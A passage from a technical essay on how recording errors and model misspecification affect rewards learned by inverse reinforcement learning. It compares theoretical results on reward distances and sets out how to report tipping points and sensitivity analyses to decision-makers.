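Hong and colleagues describe a reward by its parameters $\theta$ and measure a mistake by the squared distance $\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ between the learned and true parameters. This distance is simple, but it can be large even when the two rewards have no substantive difference.

Suppose a commuter can go straight home, for a reward of 1, or go home through a park. The walk to the park is worth 0 and the walk home from it is worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.90 per leg, the detour is worth $0+0.9\times2=1.8$, so with $\sigma=1$ the commuter takes it 69% of the time. If we add 18 to the first leg's reward and subtract 20 from the second's, the detour is still worth $18-0.9\times18=1.8$, so behaviour does not change.

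| Reward | To the park | Park to home | Straight home | Value of detour at 0.90 | Value of detour at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Shaped | 18 | −18 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

This is *potential shaping*, the general form of the accountant's evening credits and morning debits in the petrol example. The analyst gives each situation $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, here 20 for the park and 0 elsewhere, and changes the reward to

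$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\beta\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor and $s'$ the next situation. The squared distance between the two rewards in the table is $18^2+20^2=724$, although no record of the commuter's choices could distinguish them.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. One must be obtainable from the other by potential shaping, by multiplying everything by a positive number, and by *redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Their later paper uses a distance that ignores all three changes, called STARC (standardised reward comparison). To calculate it, the analyst

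1. replaces each reward with the smallest one obtainable by shaping and redistribution, where size is the square root of the sum of squares;
2. divides each result by its own size, so that both have length 1;
3. takes half the distance between them.

The STARC distance between two rewards is 0 exactly when they rank all policies alike, and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance also limits the harm from optimising the wrong reward, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. Skalse and Abate's formula gives a distance of about 0.71 for two rewards at right angles and 0.5 for two at 60 degrees, although they describe 0.5 as typical of unrelated rewards.

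### A bound on the average error

Hong and colleagues measure the gap between the true and assumed policies by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one situation, it is

$$D=\sum_a\pi^*(a)\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy that generated the data and $\tilde\pi$ is the one the model predicts for the true reward. It is zero when the two agree. If the log-probability of every action is *strongly log-concave* in the parameters, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$, then

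$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s[D]$$

The average on the right runs over the situations that people actually reach.

With plenty of data, maximum likelihood chooses the parameters with the smallest average divergence from the data. Moving from these fitted parameters to the true ones raises the divergence by at most its value at the true parameters, because divergence is never negative. Under strong log-concavity, the same move raises it by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. This quantity is therefore at most the divergence at the true parameters, which gives the bound.

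Hong and colleagues require both the true and the assumed policy to be log-concave, but this argument needs that only for the assumed one. The difference matters for recording errors. When a camera flips 2% of records, at least 2% of them will show route B however unpopular B is. The assumed logit model has no such minimum. With the errors, the log-probability of a recorded B levels off as B's popularity falls, and it stops being concave once fewer than one driver in eight takes B.

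In the route example, 99% of drivers took A but the log showed 97.04%, which gives a divergence of 0.0127. If the analyst knows that the reward gap lies between 0 and 5, the smallest curvature is $p(1-p)=0.0066$, at a gap of 5, so $2/c$ is about 300. The bound then limits the error to about 2.0 units, compared with an actual error of 1.1. If the gap could be as large as 10, the limit rises to 24 units, which is too large to be useful. The guarantee is weakest when nearly everyone makes the same choice, because the curvature is then close to zero. Flips also distort the size of a gap most in such data.

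Strong log-concavity can also fail for ordinary reasons. Hong and colleagues describe it as requiring that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it does not become attractive again. They give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

They also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases, and these can be very loose. For someone who discounts the future at $\beta^*$ when the model assumes $\tilde\beta$, the limit is

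$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\beta)(1-\beta^*)}\,|\tilde\beta-\beta^*|$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it comes to 500. The two-point camera error above had a divergence of 0.0127.

### An error built to mislead

Hong and colleagues prove that, without log-concavity, the reward error can be very large even when the true and assumed policies almost coincide in every situation. For any dataset of continuous actions, such as steering angles, they can construct a person who departs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet the squared error between that person's true parameters and the fitted ones exceeds half the largest value that the parameter range allows.

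In one example, the action $a$ is any number from 0 to 1 and the reward is $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. A person with $\theta$ near 1 prefers high numbers, and a person with $\theta$ near 0 prefers low ones. The only recorded choice is $a=1$, so the analyst infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. The person's true $\theta$ is close to 0, but a quirk multiplies the probability density by a billion in a tiny interval around the recorded action. The interval is so narrow that the person still almost never chooses a number inside it, so the divergence between the analyst's model and the person's actual behaviour stays small. But maximum likelihood depends on the density at the recorded action, so leaving the quirk out of the model makes the estimate of $\theta$ badly wrong.

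Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to occur exactly at the recorded actions. The quirk would also hardly affect the likelihood if the data recorded actions only to the nearest hundredth, because the interval would then be a negligible part of one bin. The theorem does not cover choices from a short menu, such as working or not working.

### Experiments with simulated and real people

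Hong and colleagues then tested whether more natural biases cause large errors. In three 8-by-4 gridworlds, an agent could head for a goal worth 3 or settle for a waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The only unknown was the goal's value, and the analyst considered 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping and were too keen on the goal. Others discounted the future too heavily and preferred the waypoint.

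The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 possible values, and each estimate used 10,000 observations. The simulated pilots misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished learning the game. In both environments, the reward error rose less than proportionally with the divergence.

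In the test with real behaviour, ten people played a version of Lunar Lander with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. The analyst's model mixed this policy with near-optimal play. As the human policy's share grew, both the divergence and the reward error fell.

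These results are encouraging for similar problems, but each test had only one unknown number. The form of the reward was already known, so potential shaping could not create rival explanations. The test with human data also improved the model by mixing in more of the correct answer, but real improvements to a behavioural model or an error model may not move straight towards the truth.

### Opposite rewards that produce nearly the same behaviour

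Skalse and Abate allow the reward to be any function of the situation, the action and the next situation. They call a behavioural model robust to perturbation if the reward inferred from any policy within distance $\delta$ of the model's prediction is within STARC distance $\epsilon$ of the true reward. They prove that this holds exactly when the model predicts policies more than $\delta$ apart for any two rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart.

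To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the model predicts nearly the same policy for two very different rewards. If people with each reward follow the policy predicted for the other, their behaviour is close to the model's prediction, but the analyst infers the wrong reward in both cases.

Such pairs are easy to build. In the commuter example, giving the leg to the park a reward of 18 and the leg home from it a reward of −20 makes the detour worth exactly zero at a discount factor of 0.90. Suppose the reward for going straight home is $+0.01$ for one commuter and $-0.01$ for another. The first goes straight home 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. The two rewards rank every pair of policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, the maximum. A log that records 1% of the first commuter's direct trips as detours would look like the second commuter's.

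Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not remove the problem. Both rewards have a size of about 26.9, almost all from the shaping terms of 18 and −20. Skalse and Abate use this construction to prove that if the possible rewards include all those of some fixed size, no continuous behavioural model is robust to perturbation for any $\epsilon$ below 1, however small $\delta$ is. Logit choice is continuous, so the theorem applies to it.

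This mistake does little harm because the commuter barely cares which way to go. If someone acted on the wrong reward, the commuter would lose at most 0.01 units per trip. STARC divides by the size of the preference, so this mistake counts as much as reversing a strong preference. That is appropriate when the decision depends on which option ranks first, as with the nearly even split in the second constructed city, but too severe when it depends on how much people would gain or lose.

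An analyst can restore a guarantee by setting lower and upper limits on how strong preferences can be once shaping has been removed. For logit choice with finitely many situations and actions, any two rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart then produce policies at least some minimum distance apart. That distance may be tiny, and the analyst needs outside evidence for both limits.

### Slightly wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

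The commuter table also shows why a wrong discount factor matters. Suppose the commuter's discount factor is 0.90 and the analyst assumes 0.99. The original and shaped rewards produce the same records, so the analyst learns the same reward from both. But at 0.99 the detour is worth 1.98 under the original reward, well above the direct trip, and only 0.18 under the shaped reward. The learned reward must therefore be wrong for one of them. Judging the rewards at 0.90 instead does not help, because the rewards that fit the records at 0.99 conflict at 0.90.

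Skalse and Abate prove that this happens for any two different discount factors, however close, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. If shaping does not affect a model's predictions, as with logit choice, no STARC distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. When the discount factors are closer together, the potential only has to be larger. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.91, the shaping reverses the ranking when the park's potential exceeds 82. An analyst who knew that every leg was worth between −10 and 10 units could rule out that reversal. Restricting the possible rewards therefore helps, provided that the true reward satisfies the restriction.

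The same theorem holds for transition probabilities, the chances of each outcome of an action. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves. Another could give −1 for moving right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. But if the analyst believes the grid is not slippery, the first favours going right and the second penalises it.

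This result matters for recording errors because analysts often estimate transition probabilities from the same log as the choices, so misrecorded situations distort both. Many applied models let the reward depend only on the situation and action, which prevents redistributing reward between outcomes. But shaping still depends on the transition probabilities, so a sensitivity analysis should re-estimate these probabilities along with the reward each time it changes the assumed error rate.

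A wrong choice scale $\sigma$, also called the temperature, is harmless by comparison. If the assumed value is twice the true one, every learned reward doubles and the ranking of policies stays the same. The doubling would still change conclusions that depend on the absolute size of the rewards, such as the average adjustment in the intensive care study.

### How far the two papers disagree

The rewards of the two nearly indifferent commuters differ by 0.02 in one entry, so their squared distance is 0.0004. That is a trivial error by the measure of Hong and colleagues but the largest possible error by STARC. Skalse and Abate object to squared distance because it can be tiny between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders and huge between rewards that rank them identically. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist.

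Skalse and Abate also object to the assumption that only one set of parameters fits the data best, which they say fails in most real cases. Hong and colleagues make it deliberately to study misspecification separately from ambiguity. Strong log-concavity already implies much of this assumption. If some change in the parameters amounted to potential shaping, it would leave the choice probabilities the same, and $c$ would have to be zero. The reassuring bound therefore applies only after the analyst has removed the ambiguity on which the pessimistic theorems about discount factors and transition probabilities depend.

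The third difference is between worst and typical cases. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a single pair of rewards is enough to invalidate a guarantee, even if the learned reward would be accurate for almost every person. They suggest proving the guarantee only for a set of plausible rewards. If the true reward has a 95% chance of belonging to that set, and the algorithm chooses from it, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 95%.

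Which paper applies to recording errors depends on the model and the conclusion the analyst wants to draw. An analyst with a few well-identified parameters and a plausible range of error rates can calculate the divergence at each rate and use the bound, as in the route example. When the reward is flexible and people look ahead, a low error rate does not by itself justify trusting the reward. Neither result replaces testing the actual conclusion, because random flips are only one of the perturbations the theorems allow, and usually far from the worst.

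### One dataset, two very different sensitivities

A study of illness and work shows that the effect of errors in recorded behaviour depends on which conclusion is drawn. Van der Laan and colleagues reconstructed a dataset that the economist Donna Gilleskie had analysed in 1998. The data come from a 1987 American medical survey and cover 731 short illnesses among employed men, totalling 5,356 days. Each day a man either worked or stayed away, and either saw a doctor or did not. The analysis sets the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero and estimates the rewards for the other three combinations on the first day of illness.

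| Reward on the first day | Discount 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, with a visit | −2.01 | −1.91 | −1.51 | −1.32 | −1.05 |
| Absence, no visit | −0.41 | −0.34 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Absence, with a visit | −2.62 | −2.45 | −1.56 | −1.09 | −0.40 |
| Visit–absence interaction | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.21 |

The reward for absence without a visit rises from 0.18 to 0.86 as the assumed discount factor goes from 0.90 to 0.99. It is negative at a discount factor of 0.50 (95% interval −0.51 to −0.16) and positive at 0.95 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.77). An analyst could therefore report with apparent confidence either that men disliked staying at home or that they liked it, depending on the discount factor assumed before fitting.

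The interaction is the reward for combining absence with a visit, minus the separate rewards for each. It stays between −0.20 and −0.23 at every discount factor. The reason lies in how the model recovers a reward from choices. With $\sigma=1$,

$$r(a)-r(\text{work})=\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(\text{work})}-\beta\,\{\mathbb{E}[V\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[V\mid\text{work}]\}$$

where "work" means working without a visit and $V$ is the value of the days that follow. The first term comes straight from the records. The second subtracts the action's advantage for later days. The estimates imply that a day's absence leads to less valuable days than a day's work, so the more the future counts, the more rewarding absence must be to explain the same choices. In the interaction, the later effects of absence and of a visit nearly cancel, which leaves mostly the term from the records.

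The interaction is stable but not well established, because its interval includes zero at every discount factor. It may also be sensitive to recording errors, which can directly affect the choice probabilities. Some absence records give only a period and the number of days missed, so van der Laan and colleagues used a fixed rule to assign the missed days to dates. An analyst could reassign those days within each period and check whether the first-day rewards change.

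Van der Laan and colleagues also show that the logarithm of the choice probabilities can serve as a reward for comparing policies in the same environment, if the discount factor is correct. A recording error that triples the apparent frequency of a rare action would raise that action's reward by 1.1.

### Finding a credible discount factor

Each step in the illness data is a day, so a discount factor of 0.90 halves the weight of an outcome in about a week, and 0.99 halves it in about ten weeks. Estimates from other settings vary widely. *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Lau, 2024) cites a study of consumer goods that estimated discount factors from 0.357 for mayonnaise to 0.999 for peanut butter.

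Choices can sometimes provide evidence about the discount factor when something changes the future without changing today's reward. For example, people may fill more prescriptions near the end of an insurance year if their total spending is close to a threshold. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) shows that assuming today's reward is unchanged in such cases narrows the discount factor to a set of separate values, though not always to one.

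Lau notes that analysts usually fix the discount factor and at most repeat the estimation at a few nearby values, because one fit can take days or weeks. He shows how to calculate the slope of any estimate, meaning how fast it changes as the fixed parameter changes, by solving a set of linear equations instead of refitting the model. The slope is reliable only near the value where it is calculated. In the illness data, a straight line through the absence rewards estimated at discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95 would predict about −4.9 at a discount factor of zero, where the actual estimate is −0.41.

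If an estimate always moves in one direction as the discount factor rises, its highest and lowest values are at the two ends of the plausible range of discount factors, and the tipping point is easy to find. Lau gives conditions under which rewards behave this way. Even when they do, predictions about a new policy may rise and then fall, so checking only the two ends can miss the highest or lowest prediction.

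### Bounding the prediction directly

When the decision rests on a prediction, the analyst can look for its highest and lowest values without first settling on a reward. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, do this for the assumed distribution of the private values that people see and researchers do not. In outline, the calculation is

$$\min_{\theta,F}\;\text{and}\;\max_{\theta,F}\;k(\theta,F)\quad\text{subject to}\quad(\theta,F)\text{ fitting the data},\quad \mathcal{D}(F,F_0)\le\delta$$

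Here $k$ is the prediction, $F_0$ is the assumed distribution, $F$ is an alternative and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far $F$ is from $F_0$. Convex programming makes the calculation manageable by avoiding a search through every distribution. Increasing $\delta$ shows how quickly the range of predictions widens as the analyst relaxes the assumption.

In the route example, the logit model predicts that 62% of drivers would take B after a toll of 4 units. A normal distribution with the same spread gives almost the same answer. With no restriction on the distribution, the prediction could be anything from 2.96% to 100%. It is 2.96% if every driver recorded on A prefers it to B by more than 4 units and 100% if none of them does, and both cases fit the recorded shares perfectly.

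This analysis varies a modelling assumption and takes the records as correct. To include recording errors, the analyst could let the model fit any share within the Horowitz and Manski limits on the true share, instead of requiring it to fit the recorded share. If up to 2% of the camera's records may be wrong, the true share of drivers who took B is between 0.96% and 4.96%, and the lower limit of the prediction falls from 2.96% to 0.96%. The upper limit stays at 100%, so in this example the shape of the distribution contributes far more uncertainty than the camera's errors.

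## Reporting a sensitivity analysis to the people who decide

An official deciding on the toll has little use for a reward gap of 3.49, and an interval around it may not help much either. *All analysis is uncertain*, a working draft of guidance for British government analysts, suggests that a range can be less useful than a threshold, such as how many people would have to take up a policy for it to be worthwhile. A decision-maker who relies on a learned reward needs to know:

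- the target conclusion, in words that match the decision;
- which recording errors the analyst considered;
- the plausible range for each error, and the evidence for it;
- the tipping point;
- whether the tipping point lies inside the plausible range;
- what the analyst did not vary.

### Settling the question first

Drug regulators have some of the most detailed guidance on this kind of reporting. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) is the American edition of a non-binding guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies. A trial's sponsor first defines the *estimand*, a precise description of the treatment effect the trial aims to measure. The sponsor then chooses a main method of estimating it and plans one or more sensitivity analyses of the same estimand. The final report should state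 whether the sponsor planned each analysis before the trial, added it while the trial was still blinded, or added it after unblinding.

The estimand plays the same role as the target conclusion. A stable answer about which route drivers prefer today is no evidence about the toll, even if both analyses use the same route log.

The FDA also recommends planning to record why data are missing. A patient listed as lost to follow-up may have stopped treatment because the drug was not working. GPS traces raise the same problem. A receiver that lost its signal in a tunnel can leave the same gap as one that the driver switched off, but the two gaps need different error models.

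The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), a guide to checking UK government analysis, recommends involving the decision-maker before the analysis begins. The analyst and the person who commissioned the work agree on acceptable margins of error. If possible, the commissioner also explains how different degrees of uncertainty would affect the decision. In the route example, the tipping point is a flip rate of about 1.2% if the city only needs most drivers to take B. If the toll is worth introducing only when at least 55% take B, the tipping point falls to about 0.8%. The city has to choose between these targets because the log can't determine which one to use.

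The Government Analysis Function also recommends a log of assumptions that records each one's effect and reliability, the reason for it, who made it and who signed it off. Someone independent of the analyst must check the work. On delivery, the analyst explains what people can and cannot use the results for, and may set a "sunset date" after which nobody should use them. These limits matter for learned rewards because people reuse reward models. A developer might take a model fitted to one group's judgements and use it to train another language model for different users, a use that the original sensitivity analysis did not cover.

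### Tipping points in trials and public spending

The FDA names tipping-point analysis as one way to describe robustness. In this analysis, the tipping point is where the result loses its statistical or clinical significance.

In a hypothetical trial, 200 patients take a new drug and 200 take a placebo. Twenty in each group drop out before anyone measures their outcome. Of those who remain, 108 of 180 recover on the drug (60%) and 90 of 180 on the placebo (50%). Doctors would prescribe the drug only if it raised the recovery rate by at least five percentage points. If half of the placebo dropouts recovered, the placebo rate would stay at 50%, so the drug would need 110 recoveries among its 200 patients, including at least two among its 20 dropouts. Doctors would therefore decide against the drug only if fewer than 10% of its dropouts recovered, compared with 60% of the patients who stayed.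 That might be plausible if the dropouts left because the drug was not helping. If 15 of the placebo dropouts recovered instead, the drug would need at least seven recoveries among its own dropouts.

HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, calls the same idea a *switching value*. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guidance on appraising government proposals, defines this as the value a key variable would need to reach for an option to stop being value for money. Under the guidance, analysts should calculate switching values for at least the preferred option and present them with the other results.

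HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an imaginary project with an initial investment of £2 million. In present values, its benefits are £3.54 million and its other costs are £958,000. The net benefit is about £582,000, and it would fall to zero if the initial investment rose to £2.582 million, 29% above the forecast. HM Treasury also tests higher equipment costs. Increases of 20% and 40% reduce the net benefit to £507,000 and £432,000. At that rate, equipment costs would have to be about 155% above the forecast to remove the net benefit, so an official can see that an overrun on the initial investment is the greater danger.

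Analysts still need to compare switching values with the overruns that usually occur. HM Treasury tells them to correct for over-optimism using the past gap between forecasts and outcomes on similar projects. For a camera or a survey, earlier audits could provide the same kind of evidence.

### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, propose a single number that researchers could add to any table of regression results. They were responding to how rarely researchers report sensitivity. They found 64 papers published in three leading political science journals in 2017 that clearly described a strategy for identifying causes without a randomised experiment, and only four of these included a formal sensitivity analysis.

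Their *robustness value* measures how strong an omitted variable would have to be to explain away an estimated effect:

$$RV=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right),\qquad f=\frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\text{df}}}$$

Here $t$ is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error, and df is the degrees of freedom (the number of observations minus the number of coefficients). An omitted variable that explains less than $RV$ of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome cannot reduce the estimate to zero.

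Their example comes from a study of the violence in Darfur, in western Sudan. People injured in attacks on their villages were more in favour of peace than otherwise similar people in the same village. With $t=4.18$ and 783 degrees of freedom, $f$ is 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9%. An omitted variable would need to explain only 7.6% of the residual variation in both injury and attitudes to make the effect statistically insignificant.

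Cinelli and Hazlett judge whether 13.9% is large by comparing it with the influence of gender. They argue that within a village, gender probably affected who was attacked more than any unrecorded factor did, because the attackers targeted women for sexual violence. An omitted variable as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% in injury, so it could not remove the effect. A variable three times as strong as gender could cut the estimate to about a third and make it statistically insignificant.

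Cinelli and Hazlett refuse to set a general threshold for a good robustness value. A value of 15% may be reassuring when researchers know how people came to receive the treatment, but it means little when they don't. Tipping points should likewise be judged against how often the recording device is likely to err. A tipping point at a flip rate of 1.2% is worrying if the data come from a roadside camera that often photographs dirty number plates, but reassuring if they come from a device that errs once in 10,000 readings.

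### What carries over to a learned reward

The robustness value suits a linear regression with one coefficient of interest. It uses shares of variation, which have no units and do not depend on sample size. But a learned reward usually has many parameters, a scale that the analyst chose and a non-linear link to behaviour. Cinelli and Hazlett leave extending the method to non-linear models to future research.

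Benac and colleagues describe their measure of missing clinical information as similar in spirit, but for sequences of decisions. They suggest that researchers improve data collection or treat later analyses with caution when the value is large, and that a small value supports using the records to evaluate treatment policies. This advice is hard to apply because the measure has no clinical unit.

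An analyst can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping reward units out of the summary. The summary can give the size of an error as a number of records, a distance in metres or a number of votes, and the result as a share of people or an order of options. For example, readers can understand "Two misrecorded votes could change which model ranks first" without knowing what a Bradley–Terry score is.

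When a model has thousands of parameters, the analyst also has to decide which ones to report a tipping point for. Shiffman and colleagues faced this problem when they compared cells from healthy people with cells from people with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. For each gene, they estimated the smallest share of cells whose removal would reverse the result. That share was less than 1% for thousands of genes. Biologists usually interpret such results through a short list of gene sets, which are groups of genes with related functions, so the researchers tested that list too. Removing one cell out of more than 1,000 could change two or three of the top ten sets, and removing 1% to 2% of the cells could change at least half of them.

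The individual weights of a neural reward model mean even less to a reader than individual genes do, so the report should cover the few conclusions that people will act on and give a tipping point for each. One overall verdict would be misleading, because errors can reverse one conclusion and barely affect another, as in the employment survey.

### Errors that combine

The FDA warns that when analysts change several assumptions at once, they may not be able to tell which one altered the result. It prefers a structured approach and leaves joint changes to be considered case by case. However, an analyst who changes only one assumption at a time can miss harmful combinations. In HM Treasury's example, the project's net benefit would stay positive with either a 25% overrun on the initial investment or a 40% overrun on equipment. With both, costs would rise by about £650,000 and the net benefit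 would become negative.

Errors can also amplify each other. Suppose the roadside camera has two independent faults, and each flips 1% of the records. Correcting for either one alone raises the reward gap by 0.40, from 3.49 to 3.89, so the toll still moves most drivers. Correcting for both raises it by about 1.1, to nearly 4.6, and the conclusion reverses. Adding the separate effects would give only 4.3. The first correction leaves fewer drivers on B, so the second removes a larger fraction of the rest.

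Changing one error rate at a time leaves a share of the possible combinations unexplored that grows quickly with the number of rates. If each rate is one dimension of a box centred on the analyst's best guess, this method tests only points on straight lines through the centre. All those points lie inside the largest ball that fits in the box, which fills 79% of the box with two rates, 52% with three and 0.25% with ten. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli et al., 2019) reviewed highly cited papers and found that 42% failed to explore the possible combinations of inputs properly.

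An analyst can satisfy both concerns by changing each error rate alone to find the influential ones, then changing those together. For two rates, a chart can show every combination at which the conclusion reverses. For six rates, testing every combination of high and low values takes 64 fits. Those fits are easy for a ranking but require a lot of computation for a neural reward model, and they can still miss a reversal at intermediate values.

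### The toll report, written twice

Suppose that engineers tested the roadside camera before installation on 1,000 vehicles whose routes they knew, and it misread nine. A poor report to the city might read:

> The estimated reward gap between routes A and B is 3.49 (95% interval 3.37 to 3.61). A toll worth 4 units would therefore move most drivers to route B.

The arithmetic is correct, but the interval covers only sampling error. A council member would reasonably conclude that the forecast is almost certain. A better report would take about half a page:

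> The camera records are not enough to tell whether the toll would move most drivers to route B. If the camera made no mistakes, the model predicts that about 62% would take B, but that share falls below half if the camera enters the wrong route for more than about 1.2% of drivers at random. In a test before installation, the camera misread nine of 1,000 vehicles, so before fitting the model the analysts took its plausible error rate to be 0.4% to 1.7%. Across that range, and allowing for sampling error, the predicted share on B is between about 35% and 62%. The analysts did not model errors that depend on weather or lane, but whatever the pattern of errors, at least 117 of the 296 records of drivers on B would have to be wrong to bring the predicted share below half. The predicted range also leaves out a larger uncertainty, because no driver in the records faced a toll. The prediction assumes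 that drivers would value the toll at 4 units and that their choices follow a standard curve. Without the assumption about the curve, the same records are compatible with anything from 3% to 100% of drivers on B. The finding that most drivers use A today is much safer, because about 4,700 of the 10,000 records would have to be wrong to overturn it. Checking the 296 records against the original footage would show whether camera errors matter, and a short trial of the toll would test the other assumptions.

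The second version leaves the city less certain, but it gives the city two actions to consider, a cheap check of the footage and a trial that addresses the larger problem.

The placing of the third paragraph matters because a reader who saw only "35% to 62%" would think that the range covered all the uncertainty. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, from the British government's Uncertainty Toolkit for analysts, warns against offering a range as the final analysis when it omits substantial known uncertainties.

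### What to report for each kind of error

The same structure works for other recording errors, although the evidence and the units differ.

| Kind of error | What to state about it | Evidence for the plausible range | Unit for the tipping point | What reports may easily omit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrecorded actions | The rate in each direction, and whether errors persist | Re-interviews, or checks against footage or receipts | Share of all records, and share of each true action | Rates that differ between groups |
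| Misrecorded situations | The size of the error, or how often each category appears as another | Sensor tests in the conditions of use | Metres, or a misreading rate | The effect on estimated transition probabilities |
| Missing context | What the decision-maker may have known | A new sample that records it | Size relative to hiding a named variable | The possibility that some decisions were mistakes |
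| Missing stretches | Where and why gaps occur | Known trips through the same places | Share of gaps that would have to hide a different choice | Gaps that depend on the behaviour itself |
| Wrong preference labels | What the label should record, and which answers errors favour | Blind rechecking of a random sample | Number and share of labels | Errors that favour one feature, such as length |
| Planted errors | Who could alter records, and how many | Access logs and unusual voting patterns | Smallest number of chosen records | Attackers who adapt to the filters |

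The first row needs two shares because the same errors can affect 1.8% of all records but 38% of the drivers who took B, as in the route example.

There appears to be no standard for reporting how sensitive learned rewards are to recording errors. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a running document of what a deployed system is optimising and how its design changes, and that document could include the items above. The Government Analysis Function, which covers machine learning under "black box" models, recommends testing a model on data that the analyst did not use to build it and watching for changes in its behaviour. These checks are useful, but they can miss a recording error that affects the training and test data in the same way. If the camera misreads the same share of vehicles in both, a model that reproduces the camera's mistakes will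 look accurate.

### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

The best-known experiments suggest that a report like the second one will reduce readers' trust only slightly, less than analysts may fear. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty when a text stated it, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly when the text described the uncertainty in words instead of giving a numerical range.

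*Presenting and communicating uncertainty* gives advice consistent with these results. It recommends ranges over single figures, citing emerging research that decision-makers are more likely to realise a number is uncertain when they see a range. People find verbal statements of uncertainty hard to interpret and may ignore them, so "The camera may contain some errors" is a weaker warning than "nine of 1,000".

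Van der Bles and colleagues tested how people react to uncertain facts and numbers. Their experiments do not show whether an official understands a tipping point or makes better decisions after reading about one. An analyst could easily test this by showing a draft to a few officials and asking them what would change its conclusion.

### Ranges that reassure and worst cases that paralyse

An analyst who wants the toll to go ahead could assume that the camera misreads at most 1% of vehicles and report that the conclusion is robust. Comparing an omitted variable with a weak recorded one also makes a result look safer than it is, as Cinelli and Hazlett warn. Even a fair comparison can mislead if the researcher takes the recorded variable's apparent influence at face value. In their simulation, the treatment has no effect, and the omitted variable is exactly as influential as a recorded one.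 The estimate without the omitted variable is 0.5. This informal comparison suggests that including the variable would reduce the estimate to 0.31, while the correct calculation reduces it to zero.

The usual remedies are to set the ranges in advance, base them on past errors and have someone independent check them. The plan should also state which conclusion will be tested. Otherwise an analyst could replace the fragile forecast about the toll with the safer finding that most drivers use A, and truthfully call it robust. Analysts often discover new kinds of error while cleaning the data, so they need some freedom to add analyses later. The FDA's separate labels for planned and later analyses allow this and let readers take the difference into account. The case for these remedies rests mainly on reasoning and professional experience, and direct evidence that they improve decisions would strengthen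 it.

Reporting the tipping point also limits the analyst's influence, because readers can compare it with their own range. A council member who distrusts the camera test can still use the 1.2% figure.

Worst cases create the opposite problem, because a city that waited until no possible response to prices could overturn the forecast would never introduce a toll. In the Darfur study, an omitted variable that explained all the remaining variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2% of the variation in injury to remove the effect. Cinelli and Hazlett say this extreme assumption is often needlessly conservative, and suggest also showing results for variables that explain 75% and 50% of the remaining variation in attitudes. A toll report could similarly show the forecast under several plausible curves between the standard one and no assumption at all.

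How much weight the worst case deserves depends on the consequences of being wrong. The FDA says that if sensitivity analysis cannot comprehensively investigate departures from the assumptions, the chosen estimand and method might not be acceptable for decision-making. Cinelli and Hazlett worry instead that journals will reject useful research on important questions because it is fragile. Both positions are reasonable, since a licensed drug may reach many patients, while a fragile paper can give other researchers a starting point. For projects that are uncertain or hard to reverse, HM Treasury suggests considering designs that can be changed later. A toll is easy to remove, so evidence too weak to justify closing a road permanently may still justify a toll trial.

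Readers may also assume that an error does not exist because the analyst did not test it. The statement "The results are robust to recording error" can mislead them in this way if the analyst varied only random flips. Listing every untested error would not fully solve this, because *Presenting and communicating uncertainty* advises that a long list of caveats is unhelpful. It recommends putting the two or three that matter most at the front and explaining what they mean for the decision. The rest can go in the assumptions log, with the reason the analyst did not test each one, so that readers can tell an error too small to matter from one whose rate nobody knows.

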